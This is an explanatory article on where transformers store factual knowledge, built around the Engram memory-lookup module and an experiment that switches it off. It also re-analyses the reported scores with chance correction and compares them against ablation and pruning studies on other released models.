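# Where factual knowledge sits in a transformer: what switching off a memory module shows

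## What does it mean to ask where a model keeps its facts?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It learns many facts during training, and can then complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without being given a document that contains the answer. Those facts must be stored somewhere in its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Research on knowledge localisation tries to find out whether particular parts of the network hold them or whether they are spread across all of it.

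One way to investigate where a model keeps its facts is to switch off part of it after training and measure which abilities suffer. In January 2026, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and at Peking University did this with Engram, a lookup table of learned vectors that they had built into a language model. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reported that with the table switched off, the model kept 29% of its normal score on a trivia test, but 81–93% on tests of reading comprehension. Whether this means the facts were in the table depends on how a transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) produces an answer, what the tests measure, and how much the loss of an ability can reveal about the missing part.

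### One prompt through a transformer

A model given the prompt "The Battle of El Alamein took place in the country of" should continue with "Egypt". The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words; a rare name like Alamein will probably break into two or three. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The model updates the vector at each token position as it runs, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In the models that Cheng and colleagues trained, it has 2,560 numbers (their design keeps four such vectors side by side at each position) and passes through 30 blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it.

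Attention layers move information between positions. At the last fragment of "Alamein", attention can bring in information from "Battle" and "El", so that the vector there comes to represent a particular battle. The feed-forward layer, or MLP, processes each position separately, and many researchers think these layers hold the facts, including the link from the battle to Egypt. In later blocks, attention carries the information built up at "Alamein" to the end of the prompt. After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each of the about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and "Egypt" should score highest.

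Many recent models replace the single feed-forward layer with a mixture-of-experts layer, which has many smaller feed-forward layers, called experts, and a learned router that picks a few of them for each token. In Cheng and colleagues' mixture-of-experts baseline, the router picks six of 72 experts and two more always run, so the model uses only 3.8 billion of its 26.7 billion weights for any one token.

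Cheng and colleagues reproduce an example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who in 2024 translated the vector at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into words, layer by layer. After the first two layers, the translation was a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 it was a title for female sovereigns and queens consort, and by layer 5 it was the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales. Diana herself appeared only at layer 6. A model has to work out whom the words refer to before it can recall anything about Diana, and in this example that took six layers.

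### Facts in the weights, facts in the prompt

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights alone. Roberts and colleagues (2020) measured it in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* by giving a model questions with no supporting text, a task they called closed-book question answering.

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) pairs trivia questions with passages that contain the answers. One question is "In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place?" A model given only the question has to draw on its weights. In the reading comprehension version, a sentence before the question mentions "the 1942 Battle of El Alamein in Egypt", so the word the model needs is in the prompt, and attention can carry it to the place where the answer begins.

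If a model answers "Egypt" with the passage in front of it, it may have used the passage, its weights, or both, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which. Changing the passage to place the battle in Libya would help to separate them. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) cites earlier findings that models sometimes ignore supplied text and rely on knowledge stored in their weights. It also compares models' answers to the same questions with and without a paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia. The paragraph raised the accuracy of davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, by 7 points, and a model with only 2.7 billion weights did better with retrieval than GPT-3 did without it. But on questions about well-known subjects, retrieval could make large models less accurate, because the retrieved text was sometimes misleading.

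### The tests

Five benchmarks stand for the two abilities in the Engram experiment and in much of the work around it.

| Benchmark | What the model receives | Form of the answer | Score that Cheng and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Question only | Written | Exact match |
| PopQA | Question only | Written | Exact match |
| RACE | Passage and question | Choice of four | Accuracy |
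| C3 | Passage and question | Choice of two to four | Accuracy |
| DROP | Passage and question | Written | F1 (partial credit for overlapping words) |

TriviaQA has about 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts, which Joshi and colleagues gathered from 14 quiz websites. They meant it as a reading test and collected an average of six documents per question as evidence. Without the documents, the same questions test recall, which is why Cheng and colleagues list TriviaQA under knowledge.

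PopQA, built by Mallen and colleagues, is more regular. Its some 14,000 questions cover 16 types of fact from the database Wikidata, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, with a fixed template for each type. Many concern obscure subjects, and GPT-3 answered only 35% of the questions correctly. Requiring written answers does not rule out guessing altogether. Mallen and colleagues found that models could often infer a nationality from the look of a name, or answer "red" whenever a question asked for a colour.

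*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains nearly 98,000 questions on about 28,000 passages, taken from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18 and divided into a middle-school and a high-school set. In one sample passage, a girl cannot pay the postage on a letter, and a gentleman who sees this goes on to propose the postage stamp. One question asks who thought of using stamps, with Sir Rowland Hill among the four options, and many people could answer it without reading the passage.

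C3 is a Chinese counterpart, drawn from exams for people learning Chinese as a second language. Random choice scores 27.2% on its test questions. In *Investigating Prior Knowledge for Challenging Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2019) examined 600 of its questions by hand and judged that 86.8% required some knowledge from outside the passage. Nearly all of that knowledge was vocabulary, grammar and common sense, and specialised facts came up in under 1% of cases.

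*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contains about 96,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia passages, all of which an existing reading system got wrong. The answers are numbers, dates or short stretches of text, and usually require a small calculation. For example, one passage reports that a painting sold for $16.3 million against a high estimate of $12 million, and the question asks for the difference. DROP's F1 score gives partial credit for overlapping words but none for a wrong number.

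### Switching a part off

Ablation, or knockout, means switching off or replacing one component of a trained model while it runs, with all other weights unchanged. This is easy when a layer's output is a vector added to the residual stream, because the experimenter can add zeros instead and the later layers still run on what remains. Engineers also use the word for training a new model without the component, which is a different experiment because the new model can learn to do without it.

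To compare the damage across tests with different normal scores, researchers divide the score with the component off by the score with it on. The result is the retained performance. With invented numbers:

- Trivia test: 60% correct with the part on, 18% with it off; retained performance 18 ÷ 60 = 30%.
- Reading test: 80% correct with the part on, 72% with it off; retained performance 72 ÷ 80 = 90%.

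### What a dissociation can show

Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when brain damage impairs one ability and spares another. They are cautious about drawing conclusions from a single dissociation. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk normally but has trouble running. Both activities use the knee, but running strains it more. Similarly, closed-book recall in a language model might simply be more fragile than other abilities, so that almost any damage impairs it first.

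A double dissociation is better evidence because it adds a second case with the reverse pattern. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes two patients with reading disorders, CAV and PW. CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Differences in difficulty cannot easily explain both results, and researchers traditionally inferred that the brain has separate modules for the two tasks. The Engram experiment silenced only one part, so it could show only a single dissociation. A double dissociation would require finding another part whose loss ruins reading comprehension but leaves recall intact.

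Even a double dissociation would not settle where a model keeps its facts. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut showed this with a connectionist network, a small artificial neural network used to model mental processes. The network learned to get from the spelling of 40 words to their meanings, which Plaut represented as sets of features, with more features for concrete words than for abstract ones. Cutting connections near the spelling end hurt mainly abstract words, while cutting connections to a group of "clean-up" units, which help the network settle on a correct meaning, hurt mainly concrete words. This was a double dissociation, but no part of the network was a store for either kind of word. McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization* that concrete words relied more on the clean-up connections because their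 meanings were richer, while abstract words depended more on the direct route.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the exercise in a simpler network with no intermediate layer. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and deleted between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Deleting connections between spelling and meaning left some copies worse at abstract words and others worse at concrete ones, even though the damage was in the same place each time. Deleting connections among the meaning units hurt concrete words more, with a few borderline exceptions. So the network had developed a division of labour that was not part of its design.

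Two reasons for distrusting double dissociations in artificial networks do little to undermine the Engram result. Bullinaria argues that many of these dissociations come from the networks' small size. When a network has few units, each can act as a module in its own right, and losing it produces erratic results. In simulations by Bullinaria and Nick Chater, the apparent double dissociations shrank to single ones as the networks grew, and the Engram model is enormous by comparison. The second reason is chance. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found that the striking cases in their network were the tails of a bell curve. But the Engram experimenters silenced one whole module that they had chosen in advance, rather than picking the most dramatic case from a hundred random lesions.

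Plaut's own result is harder to set aside. Bullinaria accepts it, and sees the disagreement as one about whether to call the two damaged locations "modules". That question hardly arises in a model with Engram, because the table is a separate part by construction. The explanation still applies, though. Losing a part can harm one ability most because that ability relies on the part most heavily, even if the part doesn't contain the material the ability draws on.

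### Needing a part, and finding the facts in it

Suppose that switching off one part of a model, called ablation, makes it lose most of its trivia score. The safest conclusion is that the trained model needs that part to answer. Ablation tests this directly, and a large drop is enough to establish it.

The claim that a part stores a fact is stronger, because it means the part contains the information that makes the answer Egypt and not Libya. A part might only turn the words "Princess of Wales" into a vector for Diana, while later layers hold the names of her children and the year of her death. Silencing that part may make the model fail every question that refers to her by that title, even though the facts are still there. To argue for storage, a researcher would also want other evidence, such as a test showing that changing the part's contents switches the answer to a different country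 chosen in advance.

Exclusive storage is an even stronger claim, which is that the facts are in this part and nowhere else. Training may well leave the same fact in two places. Switching off one copy might then have no effect on the model's answers, so a part can store a fact without the model depending on it. The answer could also disappear while a second copy survives in a form that the rest of the network does not normally use. Anyone who claims exclusivity therefore has to search the remaining network for the facts, with rephrased questions or a little retraining, and not find them.

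Cheng and colleagues concluded that their experiment confirmed Engram as the "primary repository for parametric knowledge". The experiment measured how much the model depended on Engram, whereas "repository" is a claim about where knowledge is stored, and "primary" suggests some degree of exclusivity.

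## What happened when the memory module was switched off?

Much of any text consists of names, titles and idioms whose meaning hardly changes from one document to the next. A transformer still has to work out their meaning each time. For example, it took six layers to get from "Diana, Princess of Wales" to Diana. Cheng and colleagues regard this as a waste of layers. Engram lets the model look up a vector for a short phrase directly. This revives an idea from before neural networks became dominant, when many language models counted n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens.

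### From a phrase to a stored vector

The paper's example is the sentence "Only Alexander the Great could tame the horse Bucephalus". When the model reaches the token "Great", Engram first normalises the tokens. An ordinary tokenizer gives "Great" and "great" different numbers, and a preceding space changes the number again. Engram merges such variants into one token by lower-casing them and applying a Unicode standard for equivalent characters, which shrinks the vocabulary by 23%. Fifty-four tokens, including "A", "á" and "ä", all become "a".

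Engram then takes the two n-grams that end at the current position, "the great" and "alexander the great". The lookup doesn't use any earlier words.

A table with one row for every possible n-gram would be far too large, because about 99,000 normalised tokens allow nearly 10 billion pairs and about a quadrillion triples. So Engram computes a row number from the tokens with a hash function, a fixed piece of arithmetic that scatters its inputs over the rows as if at random. Unrelated phrases will sometimes land on the same row. To limit the confusion, Engram has eight tables for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own hash function. A phrase that shares a row with "alexander the great" in one table will probably not share one in the other seven. In symbols, each lookup is

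eₙⱼ = Eₙⱼ[φₙⱼ(gₙ)]

where gₙ is the n-gram of length n (2 or 3), φₙⱼ is the j-th hash function for that length, and Eₙⱼ is the table it points into. Joined end to end, the sixteen rows form one memory vector, e. In the main model e has 1,280 numbers, so each row supplies 80. Nobody writes facts into the rows. Training adjusts them along with the model's other weights, and each row learns from whichever phrases hash to it.

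### The gate and the way back into the model

The lookup takes no account of context, so it returns the same rows for "Alexander the Great" in a biography of the king and in a review of a pub named after him. The running vector at that position, h, does reflect the context, because attention in the preceding layers has already brought in information from other words. Engram compares the two to decide how much of the memory to let through. It multiplies e by two learned matrices to get a key, k, for the comparison and a value, v, which is the content to pass on:

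k = Wₖe and v = Wᵥe

α = σ(RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(k) / √d)

RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, and the dot denotes the dot product of the two vectors, which is large when they point in similar directions. The number d is the length of h, here 2,560. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and a dot product of zero gives 0.5. This value, α, is the gate, and the module passes on u = αv. If the memory fits the context badly, α should fall towards zero, and so should u.

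A short convolution then mixes u with its counterparts three, six and nine positions earlier:

y = SiLU(Conv(RMSNorm(u))) + u

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The convolution's weights start at zero, so at the beginning of training y simply equals u. It is a minor part of the design, and Cheng and colleagues found that a smaller model trained without it did only marginally worse. Finally, the module adds y to the residual stream,

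h ← h + y

and the block's attention and mixture-of-experts layers run as usual. Because this model keeps four running vectors side by side at each position, every module has four gates. They all share the same tables and the same v.

Cheng and colleagues plotted the gates for a handful of sentences. The plotted gates were strong at the ends of fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way", and at the end of "Zhang Zhongjing", the name of a Han dynasty physician. With two modules there are eight gates per token, and the plot shows only those that best matched such phrases. They note that not every branch has a readable pattern. Some gates therefore behave as intended, but the plot doesn't show what the others do.

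Each lookup in the table covers at most three tokens. The tokenizer cuts "Bucephalus" into four, so even at the last one the lookup covers only "uce", "phal" and "us", and attention or the feed-forward layers have to put the whole name together. The lookup also doesn't depend on the question, so at the word "Great" the model fetches the same rows whether the prompt asks for Alexander's horse or his teacher. Those rows might contain enough information to produce either answer, but the backbone (everything in the model apart from the memory module) would still have to pick out the right one, so the model couldn't give a closed-book answer about Alexander from the table alone.

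### The model

The main model, Engram-27B, has 26.7 billion weights, of which 5.7 billion (21%) are in the memory. Cheng and colleagues made room for the memory by reducing the number of experts the router can choose from in each mixture-of-experts layer from 72 to 55. They put one Engram module at layer 2 and another at layer 15, out of 30. Each module reads sixteen rows per token, or 2,560 of the memory's 5.7 billion numbers.

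The researchers chose the size of the memory after smaller experiments with models of 5.7 and 9.9 billion weights. They held the total size and the computation per token fixed and shifted weights from experts to memory. The models predicted new text best when the memory got about 20–25% of the weights that are idle for any given token. Giving it much more made the predictions worse, because the memory is a table and can't replace the computation that experts do.

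Training ran for 50,000 steps on 262 billion tokens. The memory was present from the first step, so the backbone never ran without it during training.

### Why look phrases up early?

If the second block can fetch a vector for Diana, the next four blocks don't have to build one and can be used for something else. Cheng and colleagues argue that Engram in effect makes the network deeper, and they offer several pieces of evidence.

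The logit lens applies a model's final conversion, from vector to token scores, to the vector at an intermediate layer. This gives a rough picture of what the model would predict if it stopped there. At the same layer, Engram-27B was closer to its final prediction than a model of equal size without the memory, and the difference between the two models was largest in the early blocks.

Centered kernel alignment, a standard index of how similarly two models represent the same inputs, matched layer 5 of Engram-27B most closely with about layer 12 of the other model. The comparison used only the vectors at the last token of named entities, where a phrase lookup ought to help most, so the seven-layer lead may be smaller elsewhere in a text.

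A third experiment varied the position of the memory in a 12-layer model. A single module worked best at layer 2 and became steadily less useful in later layers. It also did worse at layer 1, probably because no attention layer has run before that point to give the module's gate any context. Splitting the memory between layers 2 and 6 worked slightly better than putting it all at layer 2.

This evidence supports the claim that Engram takes over some of the early work of recognising phrases, which is different from storing facts about what the phrases name.

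### The experiment

Cheng and colleagues completely suppressed the memory's output while the model was answering questions. If the retrieved rows are replaced with zeros, the key, the value and the convolution output are all zero, so the residual stream passes through each module unchanged. They tested the model on twenty benchmarks without retraining it.

| Group in the paper | Benchmark | Task | Retained performance |
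|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | C3 | Chinese passages with questions | 93% |
| | RACE-Middle | English exam passages, middle school | 89% |
| | RACE-High | English exam passages, high school | 84% |
| | DROP | Passages with questions that need small calculations | 81% |
| Commonsense reasoning | HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 85% |
| | ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 81% |
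| | PIQA | Everyday physical know-how | 81% |
| Knowledge-intensive reasoning | CMMLU | Chinese exam questions in many subjects | 78% |
| | MMLU | English exam questions in many subjects | 75% |
| | MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 72% |
| Code | CruxEval | Predicting the input or output of short programs | 76% |
| | MBPP | Writing short programs | 68% |
| | HumanEval | Writing functions from a description | 58% |
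| Algorithmic reasoning | BBH | A mixed set of hard reasoning tasks | 67% |
| | GSM8K | School mathematics word problems | 62% |
| | MGSM | GSM8K problems translated into other languages | 44% |
| | MATH | Competition mathematics | 36% |
| Factual knowledge | TriviaQA-ZH | Trivia in Chinese (DeepSeek's internal test) | 44% |
| | PopQA | Short questions about people, films and places | 44% |
| | TriviaQA | Trivia in English | 29% |

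Engram-27B normally answers 50.7% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so retaining 29% of that score means getting about 15% right. It retained at most 44% of its normal score on each of the three tests of factual knowledge, which Cheng and colleagues took as confirming that the module is the main store of parametric knowledge. They were more cautious about reading comprehension, where the model's resilience suggested to them that such tasks rely mostly on the backbone's attention.

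The other results fit this account less well. The model kept only 36% of its score on MATH, less than on two of the three factual tests, and 44% on MGSM, the same as on PopQA. Yet a school word problem includes the facts needed to solve it, such as the number of apples. MGSM is especially hard to explain if the module is a store of facts, because its problems are translated from GSM8K, yet the model kept 18 points less of its score on MGSM than on GSM8K. One explanation is that the model uses the memory table to interpret words and phrases, and relies on it more in some languages than in others. If so, part of the loss on trivia could also come from failing to understand the question.

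The model also kept 81–85% of its score on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and PIQA, which supply no passage to consult. That is about as much as it kept on RACE-High and DROP, which do supply one. It kept 75% on MMLU, which tests a great deal of factual knowledge. HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge, PIQA and MMLU are all multiple-choice, so a model can score points on them by guessing, and that alone may account for some of the difference from TriviaQA.

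Cheng and colleagues gave priority to factual knowledge and reading comprehension, which they described as the two extremes of sensitivity. They did so because switching off the memory after training makes the backbone work under different conditions from those in which it learned. They thought this mismatch could add noise to scores on complex tasks that mix several abilities.

The warning is sound, but it applies more widely than the paper says. Every prompt, including a trivia question, goes through the same altered network. Whatever the task, later layers that were trained to use a vector for "Alexander the Great" will receive something unlike what they were trained on. Given the result for MATH, factual knowledge isn't clearly the most affected ability. If the mismatch explains why mathematics collapsed, it might explain some of the collapse in trivia too. The paper does not report switching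 off anything else of similar size, such as a group of experts. That test would have helped to show how much damage of this kind any large loss causes.

### The same test on released models

Several developers have since released models with large n-gram memories. One attraction is that these memories can be cheaper to store. The row numbers depend only on the input tokens, so the software can work them out in advance and fetch the rows from a computer's ordinary memory instead of the scarce, expensive memory on its AI chips. Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion weights to an 8-billion-weight model in this way, and it slowed the model by only 2.8%.

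In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) name DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as models with such memories. They cite the Engram ablation as a sign that developers could separate factual storage from general computation, and propose a method for updating a model's facts by changing only the table.

In *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablation on both models and on a third, Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Lite. They wanted to compress the tables without harming the models, and for comparison they also ran each model with every lookup returning zero. The tables are much larger than Engram-27B's: 196.6 billion weights in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 51.2 billion in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and 31.4 billion in LongCat-Flash-Lite.

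The table below gives scores with the memory on and off, and the retained performance in brackets. EntityQuestions contains short factual questions about named people, places and things. In SQuAD the model has to find the answer in a Wikipedia paragraph, and Belebele is a reading test with four options per question.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | LongCat-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
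| TriviaQA | 87.9 → 75.0 (85%) | 82.3 → 73.4 (89%) | 68.5 → 31.2 (46%) |
| PopQA | 44.2 → 20.9 (47%) | 36.3 → 26.6 (73%) | 26.6 → 11.8 (44%) |
| EntityQuestions | 44.8 → 15.0 (33%) | 37.2 → 20.5 (55%) | 28.8 → 10.1 (35%) |
| MMLU | 88.2 → 82.2 (93%) | 86.8 → 85.9 (99%) | 80.8 → 28.5 (35%) |
| SQuAD | 89.4 → 88.7 (99%) | 95.3 → 94.8 (99%) | 87.4 → 78.6 (90%) |
| Belebele (English) | 98.2 → 97.4 (99%) | 97.6 → 97.4 (100%) | 96.4 → 23.8 (25%) |
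| GSM8K | 96.4 → 95.8 (99%) | 87.6 → 83.0 (95%) | 90.8 → 13.0 (14%) |
| HumanEval | 97.6 → 90.2 (92%) | 95.7 → 94.5 (99%) | 68.9 → 9.1 (13%) |

The contrast between recall and reading is clearer in the DeepSeek and Qwen models than in the original experiment. Reading scores barely moved, and the models kept 95% or more of their school mathematics scores, compared with 62% in the original experiment. Since nearly everything except factual recall survived, general damage to the network is unlikely to explain the remaining losses.

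But the same results count against calling the table the main store of these models' knowledge. Without it, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still answered 75% of the TriviaQA questions, far more than Engram-27B did with its memory on. The backbone can evidently produce most of those answers by itself. The two experiments are only roughly comparable, because Han and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere, while Cheng and colleagues required an exact match. The models also differ in size and training, so the scores alone can't explain why DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash retained so much more of its trivia accuracy.

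Han and colleagues sorted 5,000 PopQA questions into five groups by how well known their subjects are. Switching off the table cut DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy from 68.3% to 52.0% for the best-known subjects, so it kept about three quarters of its score. For the middle group, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 10.8%, little more than a quarter of the original score. The pattern was milder in the Qwen model, which kept 90% of its score for the best-known subjects and 55% for the middle group. In these two models, the backbone can answer questions about many famous subjects without the table but depends heavily on it for more obscure ones. This would also help explain the gap between TriviaQA and PopQA, if trivia enthusiasts tend to ask about things that many people have heard of.

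LongCat-Flash-Lite behaved quite differently. It lost most of its factual recall, but it also lost nearly all of its ability in mathematics and programming, and could no longer do even primary-school arithmetic. On reading comprehension, it scored no better than chance on Belebele but kept 90% of its score on SQuAD, which tests whether a model can find answers in a paragraph. Results from TriviaQA and SQuAD alone would therefore have suggested that the model had lost facts but kept comprehension.

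The way the memory joins the model may be part of the reason. Cai and colleagues describe LongCat as adding the retrieved vectors directly, whereas Engram passes them through a gate first. Training with a gate exposes the backbone to cases in which the memory contributes almost nothing, and such cases were probably rare in LongCat's training.

Han and colleagues also tried replacing every row with the average row of its table instead of with zeros. They measured how far each model's predictions moved from normal using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, average rows caused a shift of 0.52 and zeros a shift of 0.77. Since an average row holds no information about any particular phrase, about a third of the shift from zeroing the table came from the zeros themselves rather than from the loss of the rows' contents.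 In the Qwen model, both methods caused almost the same shift, about 0.31. In LongCat-Flash-Lite, average rows caused a larger shift than zeros, 3.44 against 2.89.

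## Do the scores really separate facts from comprehension?

The Engram result depends on comparing percentages from tests that award marks in different ways. A model gains almost nothing by guessing when it has to write an answer such as "Egypt", but it gets half the marks by guessing when it has to pick one of two options. It will keep most of those marks however badly the network is damaged.

### Taking out the guesses

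Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, and that random guessing alone scores c. Its total score s is then

s = k + (1 − k)c, which gives k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

Dividing k with the memory off by k with the memory on gives the chance-corrected retention. The term 1 − c cancels, leaving

(ablated score − chance) / (full score − chance)

The correction matters most for PIQA, the test of everyday physical know-how, because each question has only two options and chance is 50%. Engram-27B normally scores 73.5%. If it retains 81% of that, its score with the memory off is 0.81 × 73.5 = 59.54%, and

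(59.54 − 50) / (73.5 − 50) = 9.54 / 23.5 = 41%

So the model lost well over half of its score above chance, although its uncorrected score fell by a fifth. The table below repeats the calculation for other tests.

| Benchmark | Chance | Memory on | Memory off | Retained | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 27.2 | 63.6 | 59.1 | 93% | 88% |
| RACE-Middle | 24.6 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 89% | 84% |
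| DROP | near 0 | 59.0 | 47.8 | 81% | about 81% |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 72.7 | 61.8 | 85% | 77% |
| RACE-High | 25.0 | 78.2 | 65.7 | 84% | 76% |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25 | 73.8 | 59.8 | 81% | 71% |
| CMMLU | 25 | 61.9 | 48.3 | 78% | 63% |
| MMLU | 25 | 60.4 | 45.3 | 75% | 57% |
| PopQA | near 0 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 44% | about 44% |
| PIQA | 50 | 73.5 | 59.5 | 81% | 41% |
| TriviaQA | near 0 | 50.7 | 14.7 | 29% | about 29% |

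The chance levels for RACE are the scores that Lai and colleagues got from random guessing. For C3, Sun and colleagues report a chance level of 27.2%. This is higher than 1 ÷ 3.8, or 26.3%, where 3.8 is the average number of options per question, because some questions have only two options.

Cheng and colleagues do not name the model whose memory they switched off. These figures assume it was Engram-27B, their main model. They also trained Engram-40B, which has a larger memory of 18.5 billion weights. Using its normal scores instead would put the corrected figure for PIQA at 45% and leave MMLU at 57%. Rounding adds a little more uncertainty, since a reported retained performance of 81% on PIQA could be anything from 39% to 42% after correction.

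After the correction, reading comprehension still holds up well and TriviaQA is still at the bottom, but the middle of the table changes. PIQA drops to the level of the factual tests, although its questions are about things like how to use household objects, not names and dates. There would be no obvious reason for this drop if the memory mainly stored facts about people and places.

The same correction makes a larger difference for LongCat-Flash-Lite, one of the released models that Han and colleagues tested. With its memory off, the model kept 35% of its MMLU score before the correction and 6% after it.

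The formula has its own weakness because it treats knowledge as all or nothing. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess correctly 50% of the time rather than 25%. Chance is also not exactly zero on tests with written answers. If 3 of Engram-27B's 19.4 points on PopQA came from lucky guesses, such as inferring a nationality from a surname, and those answers stayed correct with the memory switched off, the corrected figure would fall from 44% to 34%.

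Multiple choice also helps the model in a way that no formula can correct for, because the prompt contains the correct answer. A model that knows too little to produce "Sir Rowland Hill" may still know enough to pick his name over three others. This may partly explain why scores on MMLU, which is full of facts, held up better than scores on TriviaQA. If so, the model with its memory module switched off could still recognize some facts that it could not produce.

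### How much reading is there in a reading score?

A reader can answer some of the questions on RACE's postage-stamp passage from general knowledge, but not the one about why the girl handed the letter back. She did so because she had already read the message in the signs on the envelope, which a reader can learn only from the passage. The obvious but wrong answer is that she had no money.

Sun and colleagues examined 150 RACE questions and judged that only 0.7% could be answered without the passage. But Liusie and Raina (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, found that systems without access to the passage did much better than chance, and that people could often answer the same questions without it too. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) reported that such a system was 59.1% accurate on RACE++, an enlarged version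 of RACE.

*Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) gives a similar figure, 59.4%, compared with 86.8% for a system given the passage. It also covers English exams at four levels of difficulty. Without the passages, accuracy stayed between 49% and 51% at every level. With them, it ranged from 90.4% at the easiest level to 56.9% at the second hardest, where the passages added only about five points.

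These systems had trained on thousands of RACE++ questions, so they had probably learned how examiners write right and wrong options. Engram-27B saw only five examples in its prompt and would probably do worse without the passage. But its RACE score alone doesn't show how much of it came from reading.

With the memory off, Engram-27B's score on RACE-High falls from 78.2% to 65.7%. The published figure of 84% retained is compatible with either a large loss of reading ability or none. Suppose the intact model could get 59% without the passages, so that the passages add 19.2 points. If switching off the memory left that 59% unchanged, the passages would now add only 6.7 points, and the model would have lost about two thirds of its ability to use them. If its score without passages fell to 46.5%, they would still add 19.2 points, and its reading would be undamaged.

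So prior knowledge can skew the reading score in either direction. Knowledge that remains in the backbone raises the score and hides damage to comprehension, while losing the knowledge stored in the memory lowers the score even when comprehension is intact. Running RACE without its passages, once with the memory on and once with it off, would show which of these happened.

### The fairest pair in the table

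DROP and TriviaQA avoid most of these problems. Both require a short written answer in English, usually a name, a date or a number, so guessing contributes little. The model's normal scores on the two tests are also fairly close, at 59.0 and 50.7, so neither score had much further to fall than the other. With the memory switched off, the DROP score fell to about 48 and the TriviaQA score to about 15.

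The two scores still aren't directly comparable. DROP's scoring is more lenient than TriviaQA's, so if switching off the memory module made the model's wording slightly less exact, the model would lose more on TriviaQA. Cheng and colleagues also put one worked example in the prompt for DROP and five for TriviaQA. Guessing is easier on DROP because the passage limits the likely answers. If a question asks for a number of yards and the passage contains six numbers, picking one of them will sometimes work. Allowing ten points for such guesses would lower DROP's retention from 81% to 77%.

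One difference works in the opposite direction. DROP questions often require arithmetic, and the ablation badly hurt performance in mathematics, so some of the loss on DROP may have nothing to do with reading. Together, these effects are far too small to close a gap of 52 percentage points, so the contrast between recall and reading is real, at least in this pair.

The harder problem is that the two tests contain different questions about different things. A trivia question may depend on a rare name that the model can no longer interpret without its phrase lookup, whereas a DROP passage surrounds its names with context and often repeats them. A better comparison would keep the question the same and change only whether the model gets a passage.

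### The same question with and without a passage

In this design, a researcher asks where the Battle of El Alamein took place, first with no supporting text and then with an article about the battle. The researcher then repeats both tests with the component switched off, which gives four scores. If the component matters only for recall, switching it off should sharply reduce accuracy without the article but barely change accuracy with it. None of the twenty benchmarks in the Engram ablation provides such a pair, but researchers have used this design, or something close to it, on ordinary transformers.

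In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) studied what language models lose when engineers shrink them. They pruned models including Meta's OPT and LLaMA with 13 to 33 billion weights by setting a share of the individual weights to zero. Their main method, SparseGPT, works layer by layer, removing the weights that contribute least to each layer's output and adjusting the rest to compensate. They did not retrain the models. For each test, they measured how much they could prune before average accuracy across four models fell by more than 5% of its original value.

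| Test | What the prompt contains | Share of weights they could remove |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Question only | 30% |
| WebQuestions | Question only | 40% |
| TriviaQA, 881 questions | Question and supporting document | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions | Question and supporting passage | 60% |
| DisentQA | Question and a passage with a made-up answer | 70% |
| Linear classification | 32 labelled examples of an invented rule | 60% |

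DisentQA's passages are altered to support false answers, so a model can't answer correctly from memory. Facts from training don't help with the invented rules either, because each prompt lists labeled sets of four numbers and the model has to work out from them how to label a new set.

Pruning sometimes improved the DisentQA scores, by 9.7% for the 30-billion-weight OPT model, possibly because true answers from memory compete with false ones from the passage and pruning had weakened the memories. If so, the test overstates how well a pruned model reads, and the 70% figure may be too high.

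The gap between recall and reading was also narrower with a simpler pruning method called Wanda, which allowed 30% pruning on TriviaQA without documents and 40% with them. The two TriviaQA tests did not use exactly the same questions, because the researchers had to restrict the version with documents to the 881 questions, out of nearly 8,000, whose documents fitted into the models' prompts.

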